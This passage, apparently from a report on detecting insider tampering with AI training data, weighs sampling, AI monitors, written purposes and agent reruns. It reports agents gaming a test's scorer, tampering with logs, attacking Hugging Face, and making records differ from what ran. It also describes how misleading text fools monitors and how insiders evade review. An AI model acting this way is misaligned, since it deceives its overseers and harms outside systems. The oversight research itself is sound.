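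Some useful steps in a plan also fall outside any such boundary. The engineer might ask an agent to change a general-purpose tool for shortening files so that it tends to keep the chief executive's answers. When the data team later runs the tool for its own reasons, the only sensitive instruction in the log comes from an innocent person. A small research dataset might attract no attention until somebody adds it to the released model's training mix months later. An insider who knows where the boundary lies can keep the revealing instructions outside it.

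A developer can sample the remaining instructions at random, but a small sample offers little protection. One full-time reviewer could read about 0.1% of them. If the reviewer recognized half of the malicious instructions they read, they would have about a 1% chance of catching an insider who put all 20 malicious instructions in this group. The developer would do better to widen the boundary whenever a new tool or dataset begins to feed into training, and then go back and read the instructions that created it.

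### How brokerage firms review staff messages

US broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers or on their own account, have had to supervise their employees' messages for decades. The industry's regulator, FINRA, requires them to review correspondence with customers and any internal messages whose subject matter calls for review under securities rules. A qualified supervisor is responsible for the review. The firm must record who reviewed which message, when, and what the firm did about any serious problem. Under FINRA's rule, opening a message doesn't count as reviewing it.

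FINRA lets firms decide how much further review they need according to their risks. Its 2007 guidance on electronic messages describes keyword searches and random samples, and sets no fixed percentage for either. The rule and the guidance show that a large industry can make such review routine, but neither contains figures on how much misconduct reviewers find, so they provide no estimate of what share of misconduct the reviews catch.

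The brokers' task is also easier in one respect, because much of what their supervisors look for has recognisable wording, such as a promise that an investment can't lose money or a customer's complaint about a trade. A request to an AI research agent to improve answers about company leadership contains no such phrase. The financial industry has also struggled to archive every message. Since 2021, US regulators have imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on firms whose staff discussed business on personal phones and messaging apps, where the messages never reached the firms' archives.

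### Readers who almost never find anything

The calculations so far assume that a reviewer is as alert on the thousandth flag as on the first. In the main example, a reviewer who checks 96 flags a day, at five minutes each, would see only false alarms for about 115 working days (more than five months) between true flags.

Axelsson expected people to cope badly even with far better odds than these. He found no experiments on the subject in computer security, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. These suggested that most operators would lose all faith in an alarm by the time half of its warnings were false. He also repeated a piece of security lore from 1948, that an intruder should try to defeat a burglar alarm while the building is in normal use, because the staff are used to false alarms then. An insider could do something similar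 by sending odd but harmless requests for a few weeks, until reviewers no longer expected that person's requests to be harmful.

More recent evidence comes from Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask the user's permission before it acts. Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate is partly justified. But Anthropic believes approval can become a habit, and its testing supports this. People noticed a disguised dangerous command only 13.6% of the time.

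If log reviewers also recognized only 13.6% of malicious instructions, instead of 50%, a 10% sample would catch an insider who gave 20 of them about 24% of the time, instead of 64%. Reviewers may do better than Claude Code users because reviewing is their whole task, while the users want to get on with something else. But the engineer's requests, unlike a dangerous command, don't look dangerous even when someone reads them closely.

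Users do seem to pay attention when they have something more substantial to judge. The software blog Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, and infers that they read plans carefully but click through single prompts by reflex. The rate may instead be high because plans contain more to object to. But if Hyrax is right, a reviewer would do better with one dossier on the leadership file than with six separate entries about it. A single dossier also makes splitting easier to spot.

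Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that having a human overseer does not by itself make oversight reliable. Theirs is a position paper, but it draws on research in several fields which found that long use of automated systems harms critical thinking. They want developers to design agent systems around what overseers need in order to think, and to counteract the loss of skill. This is a reason not to give log review to people who do nothing but clear flags. Engineers who spend part of the week reviewing and the rest building datasets would keep the knowledge they need to notice an odd request.

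A developer can also measure its reviewers' attention by planting test cases. GovAI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already use synthetic attacks to check their automated monitors. If the developer put one invented malicious instruction among every 100 flags, each reviewer would see about one malicious instruction a day instead of one every five months, and the developer would learn what share of the planted instructions reviewers recognise. The result would apply only to tampering that resembles the tests, and staff would have to write new tests regularly so that reviewers didn't learn to recognise their style.

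Reviewers also need enough time for each case. Two full-time reviewers handling 50 cases a week could spend more than an hour and a half on each, long enough to open the leadership file and count whose answers the agent removed. Ten reviewers handling 1,000 flags a day would have about five minutes for each, barely long enough to read the request and find it reasonable.

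## Using AI to review the logs

Two reviewers can open files and count answers for 50 cases a week, but they need a way to pick those cases from roughly half a million weekly instructions. Developers already do something similar with reviewing models (researchers call them monitors), which are AI systems that read logs and flag what a human should look at. Most of these look for misbehaviour by agents, but Anthropic also wants AI to look for concerning behaviour by human insiders, as part of its "eyes on everything" goal.

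AI can read far more than people can. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for unauthorised internet access, it first scanned for signs such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that remained. At five minutes per transcript, a person would have needed about 767,000 hours to review them, or nearly 400 years of full-time work.

### One log, five stages

A developer could pass its instruction log through five stages. Each stage reduces the amount of text the next must process, but it can also lose or distort information.

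| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Error it can add |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | Every instruction, with its author and the agent's access | A small share of the sessions | Drops a request that looks ordinary |
| Summary | Long sessions | A page or so on each | Leaves out the one telling remark |
| Linking | Summaries and file records | Groups of related sessions | Omits a session that matters, or joins unrelated ones |
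| Closer reading | A group's original text and the files it changed | A suspicion score with reasons | Misjudges the group |
| Case file | The highest-scoring groups | A dossier for a human reviewer | Tells a one-sided story |

Even if each of the five stages keeps 90% of malicious cases, only 59% reach a person in recognisable form, because the losses multiply. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages of its monitoring.

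### What the first filter drops

*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) measured what a cheap filter saves and what it costs. In a full audit, a language model examined every action an agent took. In the cheaper version, a gate chose which actions the model would examine. On 81 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones, the results were:

| | Full audit | Tuned gate |
|---|---|---|
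| Unsafe runs flagged | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Safe runs flagged | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Average tokens per run | 47,800 | 14,600 |

Using the gate saved more than two-thirds of the computation but caught about seven fewer unsafe runs overall. The drop in false flags is less certain than it looks, because it was only from eight safe runs to four.

Some conduct is easy to filter for. When a model has reached the internet, the transcript usually contains an address, so Anthropic could start with a simple scan. A request to favour the chief executive is harder to find because it need not contain any particular string. Google's *Facade*, which has been used to look for insider threats at the company since 2018, assesses each event by its surrounding context. A filter of that kind might flag an engineer who normally works on response speed but has started editing leadership examples, even if the request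 itself is bland. It would be much less likely to flag the same edits by an engineer whose job was to write training examples.

A first filter is especially likely to miss instructions that have been split up. Suppose each of the engineer's four requests has a 1% chance of being flagged, the same as an honest instruction. The filter then has about a 4% chance of passing on at least one of them, and a 1 in 100 million chance of passing on all four. The linking stage can't connect requests that the filter has discarded. For sessions that changed training data or tests, a developer should therefore link requests first and then filter the resulting groups. File records are enough to link them without a model.

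A developer may also decide in advance to leave some traffic unread. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's document, lists the sampling rates for Anthropic's internal monitoring. One monitor read all the extended reasoning from common agent tools, but only the model's output, not the prompt. Another read both prompts and outputs, but only for 25% of impactful tool calls from common coding tools, 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use, and 0.02% of the rest.

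That arrangement makes sense for catching misbehaving agents, but it has an obvious gap for judging the people who instruct them, since the monitor with the fullest coverage did not read what the person typed. The rates may already be out of date, because Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, says the company has extended this monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

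### Shortening and linking sessions

Reviewing models can do badly on long records. *Paranoid Monitors* (Yang, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested them on artificially lengthened records of an agent handling a bank transfer task. Once a record exceeded 30,000 tokens, standard monitors gave innocent sessions higher suspicion scores than malicious ones, which is worse than guessing. The test covered only one task, and other reviewing models may do better. Still, 600 instructions of 50 tokens each would reach that length, so a developer that wants a model to read a month of an engineer's instructions at once should test it on records that long.

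Summaries make the text shorter, but the summariser has to decide what matters before anyone knows what to look for. The engineer, for instance, replied that the examples about the chief executive were good and the rest should be more like them. A fair summary might be "the user gave feedback on the first batch and asked for more consistency". This is accurate but omits the mention of the chief executive, which a reviewer needs.

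Extracting quotations is probably safer than paraphrasing. In the tests by Pramod and colleagues, a reviewing model that saw only quotes picked from the history did almost as well as a similar model that read everything. People also type much less than agents produce, so a developer could keep every human message word for word and summarise only the agent's output. This would save most of the reading and leave the best evidence of intent unchanged.

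The linking stage can miss connections between sessions or create false ones. If two engineers independently ask for examples about executives in the same week, a clustering system may group their sessions, and a model that reads the group may wrongly describe a joint effort.

### A closer reading of what people typed

One of the closest published examples of large-scale instruction review followed a mistake. For about eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's outside contractors used its models without the filters that block dangerous biological content. To find out whether anyone had exploited this, the company had Claude Sonnet 5 read every human message in the roughly 133 million affected exchanges. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

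Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and 62 remained after the company set aside red-teaming work. Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62. A model read more text than any group of people could have, and the company removed about 95% of its flags using information about who had permission to write such things.

The same information would also make an insider who worked on a red team look innocent. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that before April a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The search also had an easier target than goal tampering, because dangerous biology is a recognisable subject, while the engineer's subject, company leadership, is an ordinary one.

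For the leadership file, the stronger model would need the original text of all the linked sessions, the project plan, and the file before and after the cut. The agents' written reasoning might also help. Charnock and colleagues cite work by METR in which access to reasoning raised monitors' average catch rate from 52% to 80%. That result concerns misbehaviour by agents, but the reasoning could also help a reviewer judge what the staff member intended. For example, an agent that has read the full conversation might write "the user seems to want the chief executive to come out ahead". A reviewer should treat this as only the agent's guess.

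### The case file

At the last stage, a model writes dossiers on the highest-scoring groups for people to review. A useful dossier on the leadership file would list the six sessions in order, quote each human message, name its author, and count the file's answers from each executive's point of view before and after the cut. It would also include the best innocent explanation, such as a careless cut to meet Friday's deadline, and any evidence for it.

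A model can write a persuasive account from thin evidence, and a reviewer with 50 cases to get through may not check it. When METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, those agents were often unreliable. Each claim in a dossier should therefore link to the log entry it is based on, so the reviewer can read what the engineer wrote.

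Anthropic hopes to automate more of this work. By January 1, 2027, it wants a system that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement, though the system will start with cyberattacks by people who use Anthropic's products.

### Tests on simulated insiders

Review pipelines are hard to test on real insider cases, because known cases are rare and companies keep them private. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) simulates a company instead. A conventional program determines everything that happens there, and language models write only the text of messages and documents. The test therefore has an exact answer key and avoids contradictions, such as a chat message and a support ticket that give different times for the same event.

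The simulation runs for 51 days and produces 2,904 records, of which 106 come from the misconduct of three employees:

- Jordan is careless and leaves passwords or keys in descriptions of code changes.
- Tasha is disgruntled. Her messages turn sour, she reads other departments' tickets, and she is active at odd hours.
- Jax is malicious. He copies files to his own machine, compresses them and moves them out over three days, emails data to a personal address, and deceives colleagues. He also keeps his messages deliberately neutral.

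Ten language models read the records through a seven-day window, first to pick out suspicious people (triage) and then to reach a verdict. Flynt scored both steps with F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are true:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Eight of the ten models had the same triage score, 0.80. A model would get that score by finding two of the three insiders and accusing nobody else, since its precision would be 1 and its recall 2/3. This probably happened because the pipeline required two kinds of signal before it escalated a case, and Jordan produced only one. The engineer could go undetected under the same rule if the only trace of the plan was in the instruction log.

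The models differed more in their verdict scores, which ranged from 0.80 to 1.0, and in how many false alarms they raised on innocent records. Even models with equal verdict scores differed about a hundredfold in false alarms. For a developer whose staff write 100,000 instructions a day, that could be the difference between 100 false flags and 10,000. A developer that chose its reviewing model by F1 alone might not notice this difference.

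The hardest part of the test was working out who was to blame. In one scenario, Jax tricks a colleague over the phone and then signs in to the colleague's account, so the log records the sign-in under the colleague's name. The better models cleared the colleague, while the weaker ones recognised the attack but still accused the colleague. A model reviewing an instruction log could make the same mistake if the engineer used a colleague's session to cut the leadership file.

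*OrgForge-IT* is much easier than the engineer's case in some ways. About 3.7% of its records are genuine evidence, compared with the one in a million assumed earlier for malicious instructions. Jax's neutral tone hides his mood, but he can still be detected from his large file copies and unfamiliar devices. The engineer, by contrast, uses an approved agent on an approved dataset during working hours.

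MOLE, a 2026 benchmark by Muhamed and Smith of Carnegie Mellon University, is set at a simulated frontier AI developer where AI agents operate the employee accounts. It tests whether a reviewing model can detect what those accounts did. Even a perfect score would not show that the model could tell what a person meant by an instruction, because the same action can result from a malicious request, a careless one or an agent's own mistake.

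### Alarming words and harmless conduct

Reviewing models tend to react to alarming language even when nothing harmful follows. Pramod and colleagues tested this with 1,644 versions of their harmful sequences, altered so that the agent refuses instead of going along. They instructed the reviewing models to judge the agent's actions and set a threshold meant to flag no more than 10% of innocent sequences. Most of the models still flagged 28% to 48% of the cases in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. A model that read the whole conversation typically gave the refusal itself a suspicion score above 8 out of 10.

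Pramod and colleagues count these flags as errors because their benchmark scores what the agent did. But a refused request may be the best evidence in the log for a reviewer who is interested in the person rather than the agent. Suppose the engineer asks for examples that always take the chief executive's side, the agent refuses, and the engineer makes a bland request an hour later that the agent carries out. The refused request changed no files, but it lets the reviewer understand the purpose of the later one, which did.

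A developer therefore has to tell the reviewing model whether to judge the agent's conduct or the person's aim, and should test it on that task. A model tuned to ignore requests the agent refused would be better at supervising agents but worse at identifying malicious insiders.

Reacting to alarming words causes errors in judging intent. An engineer might write, "Draft ten answers that shamelessly flatter the chief executive, so we can train the model to avoid them." This request is honest, but it sounds much worse than the dishonest request for better leadership answers. A reviewing model that scores the wording would flag this engineer and miss the other one.

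The review also has to establish who wrote the alarming words. Agents read emails, web pages and documents, any of which may contain an instruction planted by an outsider. In another part of the benchmark, the agent met such an instruction and either obeyed or refused. Reviewing models that judged the agent's current action distinguished the two cases almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.985. When they read the same history but judged the combined aim of the requested tasks, the AUC was 0.52, close to chance, because the planted text was present in both cases. A reviewing model with that weakness might flag the engineer for a sentence in someone else's email, so the log has to mark the source of every message the agent received.

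### Errors that similar models share

A second AI review adds less when the second model is similar to the first, because similar models tend to miss the same cases. Suppose two reviewing models each miss 20% of malicious groups. If their errors are independent, both miss only 4%. If they miss the same groups, both miss 20%, and the second review costs money without catching anything more.

The true figure probably lies between the two, but the identical triage scores in *OrgForge-IT* suggest that it can be close to the worse one. The eight models probably all failed to escalate the same person. The two-signal rule was at least partly responsible, which shows that shared instructions, like shared training, can lead models to make the same errors.

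A different kind of check is likely to add more than a second run of the same model. For the leadership file, that could be a short program that counts whose point of view each answer takes, or a review by a teammate who knows that nobody ever complained about the old answers. Another company's model might also help, but using it would mean sending trade secrets outside the company or running the model in-house.

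### Log text that influences its reader

Everything a reviewing model reads can affect its judgement, including text written by the person under review. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitors. Charnock and colleagues report that misleading text in the record reliably fooled the monitors, even when a monitor had a warning about it.

Text can mislead an AI reviewer even when it isn't aimed at the reviewer. In one incident Anthropic investigated, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library during a security exercise, while repeatedly stating in its reasoning that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic later tested new monitors on the transcript, and they would have missed the incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that no real system was involved. An engineer's explanation could have a similar effect.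 If the engineer who asks to cut the leadership file adds that the finance answers were mostly duplicates, a reviewing model may accept this and never compare them.

The same investigation suggests a partial remedy. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each output from the incident without the reasoning that had led up to it. The copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that a system was real. A developer could have one model assess the leadership file before it sees any of the engineer's explanations, and have another read the conversation. If the first finds that one executive's answers were kept when the file was cut, and the second reports a routine tidy-up, a person should look at the file.

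Agents can also make the record unreliable. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood reviewed after the Hugging Face attack, agents had used techniques that made the recorded commands and outputs differ from what happened. If an agent did this while cutting the leadership file, the log might show the engineer's honest request followed by a command the agent never ran. A reviewing model that read only the log could blame the wrong party or fail to blame anyone.

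### What a clean result shows

Anthropic's discontinued check of its post-training data and rewards found nothing that existing reviews had missed. How reassuring that is depends on what the check covered, how large the sample was, and whether the reviewer could have recognised tampering.

An absence of flags can mean that nobody was recording them. The biology filters were off for Anthropic's contractors for eleven months, and the setting that disabled them also disabled the record of what they would have flagged. Anyone who checked the flags during that time would have seen none from the contractors' traffic.

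Coverage figures can mislead too. OpenAI says its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic, but the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the security evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. At Anthropic, an agent on a sensitive computing cluster deleted a large number of jobs while working for an employee whose AI use the company did not log. Staff noticed because the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent made a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

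For the part that a reviewer does read, the most a clean random sample can prove is the limit of about 3/*n* given earlier, known as the rule of three. It comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that *n* random items include no bad ones when a share *p* is bad, to 5%. It also assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad item. If the reviewer recognises each one with probability *r*, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *pr*)ⁿ, and the limit rises to:

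*p* ≈ 3/(*nr*)

Suppose a developer has a million post-training examples, including the engineer's thousand, and a reviewing model reads a random 3,000.

| Share of biased examples the reviewer recognises | Highest rate a clean sample leaves plausible | Chance of noticing any of the engineer's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 78% |
| 10% | 1% | 26% |
| 1% | 10% | 3% |
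| 0% | No limit | 0% |

The sample would contain about three of the engineer's examples. Since each might look reasonable on its own, the true recognition rate could be near the bottom of the table. A clean result would then be almost no evidence against this kind of tampering, although it could still rule out widespread crude tampering. Having AI read all million examples would remove the sampling error but not change the recognition rate. If a senior insider had tampered with the reviewing model, it would also give a clean result.

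Anthropic's check may have added nothing to existing reviews because there was nothing left to find, or because it missed the same items they did. If the existing reviews had let through ten bad items in the sample, and the new check had an independent 50% chance of recognising each, it would have missed all ten only about once in 1,000 tries. Finding none would then be good evidence that the sample did not contain ten such items. But if the new check and the existing reviews relied on similar models or similar instructions, they could have missed the same ten items every time.

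Anthropic's decision to stop may still have been sensible, since a routine check that never adds anything uses staff time that could go to a different kind of check. A developer can plant test cases here too, to learn whether the reviewer was able to find anything. It could write a few dozen leadership answers as subtle as the engineer's, hide them in the data before the check, and remove them before training. If the check finds half of them, the developer can use the second row of the table for tampering of that kind. If it finds none, a clean sample gives no reassurance about the leadership file.

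## Stated purposes and investigation after a flag

If a reviewer finds that 450 of the 500 answers left in the leadership file take the chief executive's point of view, someone has to ask the engineer why. An engineer who hears the findings first can choose the explanation that fits them best. A developer can limit this by requiring people to write down their purpose before they give a sensitive instruction.

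### A purpose written in advance

The rule could apply whenever an agent has permission to change training data, reward functions or tests. Before asking an agent to cut the leadership file by half, the engineer would fill in a short form with the reason, the expected change, anything that should stay the same, and the name of whoever wanted the work done.

The engineer might write on the form, "Shorten the file so that the run finishes on Friday. No change to the balance of viewpoints." The engineer can still lie, but a reviewer now has a dated claim to test. Suppose the file held 1,000 answers, half of them from the chief executive's point of view, and the cut left 500, of which 450 are from that point of view. A cut that ignored viewpoint would have left about 250 of those, so either the stated purpose was false or something else skewed the cut.

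A mismatch between stated purpose and result is stronger evidence of malice when honest work rarely produces one. If half of malicious authors' results contradict their stated purpose, compared with 5% of honest authors' results, a mismatch has a likelihood ratio of 10. If the form accepts a purpose as vague as "improve data quality", hardly any result can contradict it, so comparing the two is uninformative. Someone therefore has to send vague purposes back to be made more specific.

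The form also makes it harder to leave out an executive who made the request over lunch, because the engineer must name the executive or lie about who wanted the work. Filling it in takes little time. At the invented developer with 4,000 staff and 2,000 sensitive instructions a day, two minutes per form averages one minute per employee per day.

### Written reasons at the FBI

The FBI has applied a rule of this kind on a large scale. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without individual court orders. The collection includes messages to and from Americans, and FBI staff can search it for an American's name or phone number. Each search must be meant to find foreign intelligence, be based on specific facts that make success reasonably likely, and be no broader than necessary.

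The Department of Justice audits these searches, and its Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes the results. In 2018 the court that oversees the programme found that repeated improper searches broke the law. It also noted that three other agencies made staff explain searches for Americans in writing, while the FBI did not. The FBI began requiring written reasons in 2019 and tightened the rule in late 2021 by making staff explain each search in their own words.

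| Year | Reviewed searches that failed the legal standard | Searches for Americans |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9.4% | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 3.1% | 119,383 |
| 2023 | Under 1% | 57,094 |
| 2024 | Under 1% | 5,518 |

The search counts cover years that run from December to November, and the last failure rate covers April 2024 to April 2025. The 2023 rate comes from the Department of Justice's *FBI Remedial Measures Produce ~ 98% Query Compliance Rate*, which reports more than 99% compliance with the standard. Most of the improvement therefore came before April 2024, when Congress required a lawyer or supervisor to approve nearly every search for an American.

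The written reasons do not explain all of the improvement. In 2021 the FBI also stopped its systems from searching Section 702 data by default, which had caused many accidental searches, and began requiring a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. It then introduced new training. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General thinks the written reasons probably helped by making staff consider the standard before they searched, but concludes that nobody can isolate the effect. The reasons also helped auditors, because staff could not always remember why they had run a search weeks or months earlier.

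The audits are better evidence about carelessness than about dishonesty, because an employee who invented a plausible reason for a search might have passed. In the year to April 2025, DOJ lawyers reviewed 9,089 searches for Americans and found 68 that failed the standard: 37 because of typing errors, 13 because search limits were missing, and 18 because the staff member lacked sufficient grounds.

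The rule may also have discouraged proper searches. FBI and DOJ staff told the inspector general that the paperwork, audits and fear of discipline might be keeping colleagues from searches they ought to run, though nobody who ran searches said they were reluctant themselves. The number of searches rose to 7,413 in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026), but remained far below the earlier level. Researchers at an AI developer might likewise avoid useful work on training data if each request needed a form.

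### Stock reasons and unrecorded searches

The FBI's first version of the rule let staff choose a reason from a drop-down list of common situations. In 2021 the court wrote that it was "questionable how effectively" these choices served as a written statement of facts. An option such as "subject of an investigation" could apply to thousands of people, so an auditor learned little from it about any one search.

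Staff also searched many names at once under a single reason. One set of batch searches covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. An engineer could similarly write one purpose to cover a month of work on the leadership file, so a developer should require a new purpose whenever the engineer requests a different change.

At first, the system asked for the free-text reason after the search but before the employee opened the results, and some staff found ways to open them without writing anything. The FBI closed this gap in 2023 by asking for the reason before the search. Another employee wrongly labelled a search as not concerning an American, which avoided the form altogether. When DOJ lawyers checked about 11,000 searches with that label, they found 66 that did concern Americans. A developer could similarly check a sample of the instructions that their writers had marked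 as routine.

An FBI filtering tool was harder to catch because nobody had thought of it as a search. It let staff narrow results to one participant in a conversation, who might be an American, and the system kept no record of each use. DOJ lawyers noticed the tool around August 2024 and had the FBI switch it off early in 2025 until its engineers added record-keeping and prompts.

Filters have remained a problem, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. In March 2026 the court reportedly objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approval, written reasons or records. The opinion was still unpublished in late October, and EPIC, a privacy group, has sued for its release. Eight days after the ruling, ODNI's *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), an official fact sheet, reported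 a compliance rate of 98.9%. That rate covers searches the FBI itself had identified as concerning Americans, so unrecorded filter use could not lower it.

Similarly, if a form appears only when an agent edits training data directly, an engineer who changed the general-purpose tool for shortening files would never see it, and the developer's compliance rate would stay high.

### Looking for the reason in other records

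Hospital staff open patient records too often to write a reason each time. *Explaining accesses to electronic medical records using diagnosis information* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2012) describes a system that tries to infer the clinical or operational reason from data the hospital already holds. For example, an appointment explains why a doctor opened a patient's record, and a diagnosis may explain why a specialist did. Auditors can then concentrate on the accesses the system can't explain.

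According to its developer, Fabbri, the system filters out 95% to 99% of accesses, which would save a great deal of reading. Fabbri made this claim in a presentation included in Internet2's *Analysis and Tools for Auditing Insider Accesses* (2017), after the research had led to a company. Hedda, Malin and colleagues (2018) studied 8 million accesses from a single week in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Auditing Rules for Electronic Health Record Systems*. At that volume, the claimed filter would still leave between 80,000 and 400,000 accesses a week to examine.

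Hedda and colleagues studied rules that treat certain accesses as high-risk, such as opening the record of a relative or co-worker. They asked how many of these accesses had a clinical explanation, for example that a nurse was treating a co-worker. The same check would help a developer avoid accusing an engineer who had a good reason to edit the leadership file.

For the engineer's request, the equivalent of an appointment would be a user complaint, a failed test or an entry in the project plan. These records can be more trustworthy than the engineer's form because other people wrote them, often before the request. If the engineer's agents wrote the project plan, though, it adds little evidence beyond the form.

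An explanation for the access does not prove good intent. A doctor who has an appointment with a patient may also read parts of the record out of curiosity. Similarly, a system of this kind would probably treat any edit as explained if the engineer's job is to improve the leadership answers.

Research also changes direction more than a medical appointment or an intelligence search does. A researcher may start by shortening a dataset, notice that the answers are repetitive and end up rewriting half of them. No earlier record would explain that decision, and the result would no longer match the stated purpose. If 40% of honest projects depart from their stated purpose, instead of 5%, the likelihood ratio of a mismatch falls from 10 to 1.25. A developer could let researchers amend the purpose as they go, if the log keeps the earlier version and the time of the change. An amendment the researcher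 writes before seeing the new file is much more useful than one written after a reviewer asks about it.

### The author, an accident or the agent

A mismatch between the stated purpose and the result has at least three possible explanations. The engineer may have wanted the skewed file, may have given a careless instruction and never checked the result, or may have given a reasonable instruction that the agent exceeded.

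The third explanation has become more credible since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents went far outside their task and attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised shared message board. The three investigators, from METR and Redwood, worked at OpenAI for a total of six days.

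The agents were taking a security test called ExploitGym. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments) were involved. They found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. An investigator who knew only that a person had started the test and that a company's systems had then been attacked could easily have blamed that person.

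Agents can also cause harm without anything like a plan. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on applying personnel security to AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) argue that a model's apparent deceit may be an unintended result of ambiguous prompts or patterns in its training data. If the engineer's request is vague, the engineer and the agent can share responsibility.

For some purposes, a developer does not need to decide between them. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, call the risk from AI models with privileged access "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by human insiders, and point out that insiders can do harm unwittingly. The developer should keep the skewed file out of the training run whoever caused the skew, but it needs to determine the cause before it disciplines the engineer or lets the same agent edit another dataset.

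### What can separate the explanations

Several kinds of evidence would point in different directions in the engineer's case:

| Evidence | Towards a malicious author | Towards a careless author | Towards the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up messages | The engineer asks for more answers like the chief executive's | The engineer never mentions the cut again | The engineer objects, and the agent makes a similar cut |
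| What the engineer read | The engineer opened the list of removed answers and approved it | The engineer approved a summary without opening the list | The agent's summary left out the imbalance |
| Other projects | The engineer's work with other agents has the same tilt | The engineer's other errors favour nobody in particular | Other people's work with the same agent has the same tilt |

People often approve agents' actions by habit, so an approval does not prove that the engineer reviewed the cut. The log should record what was on the screen when the engineer approved the cut and whether the engineer opened the file, although opening the file does not prove that the engineer counted the viewpoints.

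Repetition can be strong evidence if investigators account for chance. If careless cuts are equally likely to help or hurt the chief executive, five independent cuts will all help in 1 case out of 32. But a developer that searches the work of 200 engineers, each with five such cuts, should expect to find about six engineers with this pattern even if everyone is honest. The pattern is stronger evidence if investigators choose which projects to examine before they know the results. They should also check the agent, since a model that tends to keep the most senior person's answers could bias all five files in that person's favor, whoever the author is.

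Investigators can easily find evidence about who benefits, but they can also easily give it too much weight. The chief executive gains from the skewed file but may know nothing about it. The engineer may gain only if the chief executive learns of the favour. A recent promotion or private meeting would give investigators a reason to ask more questions, though many innocent engineers have these too. Someone who wanted to damage the chief executive could even plant the bias, hoping it would be discovered.

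Investigating the agent can take much longer than interviewing the engineer. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR thinks investigators should establish after an agent seriously misbehaves, including how its reasoning developed, whether it took steps to deceive people, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so a developer could probably fully investigate only a few cases.

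### Rerunning the instruction

A cheaper test would be to give the same instruction to the same agent again and see how often the skew returns. This is a proposal, since there seems to be no published trial of reruns as a way to decide between a person and an agent. For the leadership file it could work like this:

1. Restore the version of the model that the engineer used, along with the original file, standing instructions and permissions.
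2. Run the request to cut the file 100 times in an isolated environment, without the engineer's other messages.
3. Run it another 100 times with those messages included.
4. Count how many runs in each set leave at least 450 of the chief executive's answers among the 500.

If the skew appears in 5 runs without the messages and 80 with them, something the engineer wrote probably caused it. The investigators can then remove one message at a time to find out which one caused it. They would still have to judge whether an honest person might have written that message.

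If the skew appears in 80 runs of each set, the bare request was enough to produce it. For example, the chief executive's answers may have come first in the file, and the agent may usually keep the beginning. This result supports carelessness as the explanation, but an engineer who had tried the request beforehand could have chosen it for this effect, so investigators should search the log for earlier trials.

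If the skew never appears in 100 runs, its rate under those conditions is below about 3%, by the rule of three. The original could have been a rare lapse by the agent, or the rerun could be missing something that contributed to the skew. Rare lapses are also more common among flagged cases than their overall rate suggests, because investigators look at results that went wrong. If one in 100 of the developer's 2,000 daily sensitive instructions led to a lapse, there would be 20 lapses a day.

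The test becomes less reliable over time because the developer may retire the model or a web page the agent read may change. Reruns will lack any instruction the engineer gave aloud or through an unlogged channel. Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test.

The Hugging Face incident would be especially hard to rerun. The agents influenced each other through the message board, so a single agent given the original instruction might do nothing unusual. The agents also behaved differently from one another. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* quotes one agent that called another's actions malicious and decided not to participate.

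### From a question to an accusation

The evidence that justifies a question is much weaker than the evidence that justifies a dismissal. If *p* is the probability that the author is malicious, *C* the cost of a step when the author is honest, and *B* the benefit when the author is malicious, the step is worth taking when:

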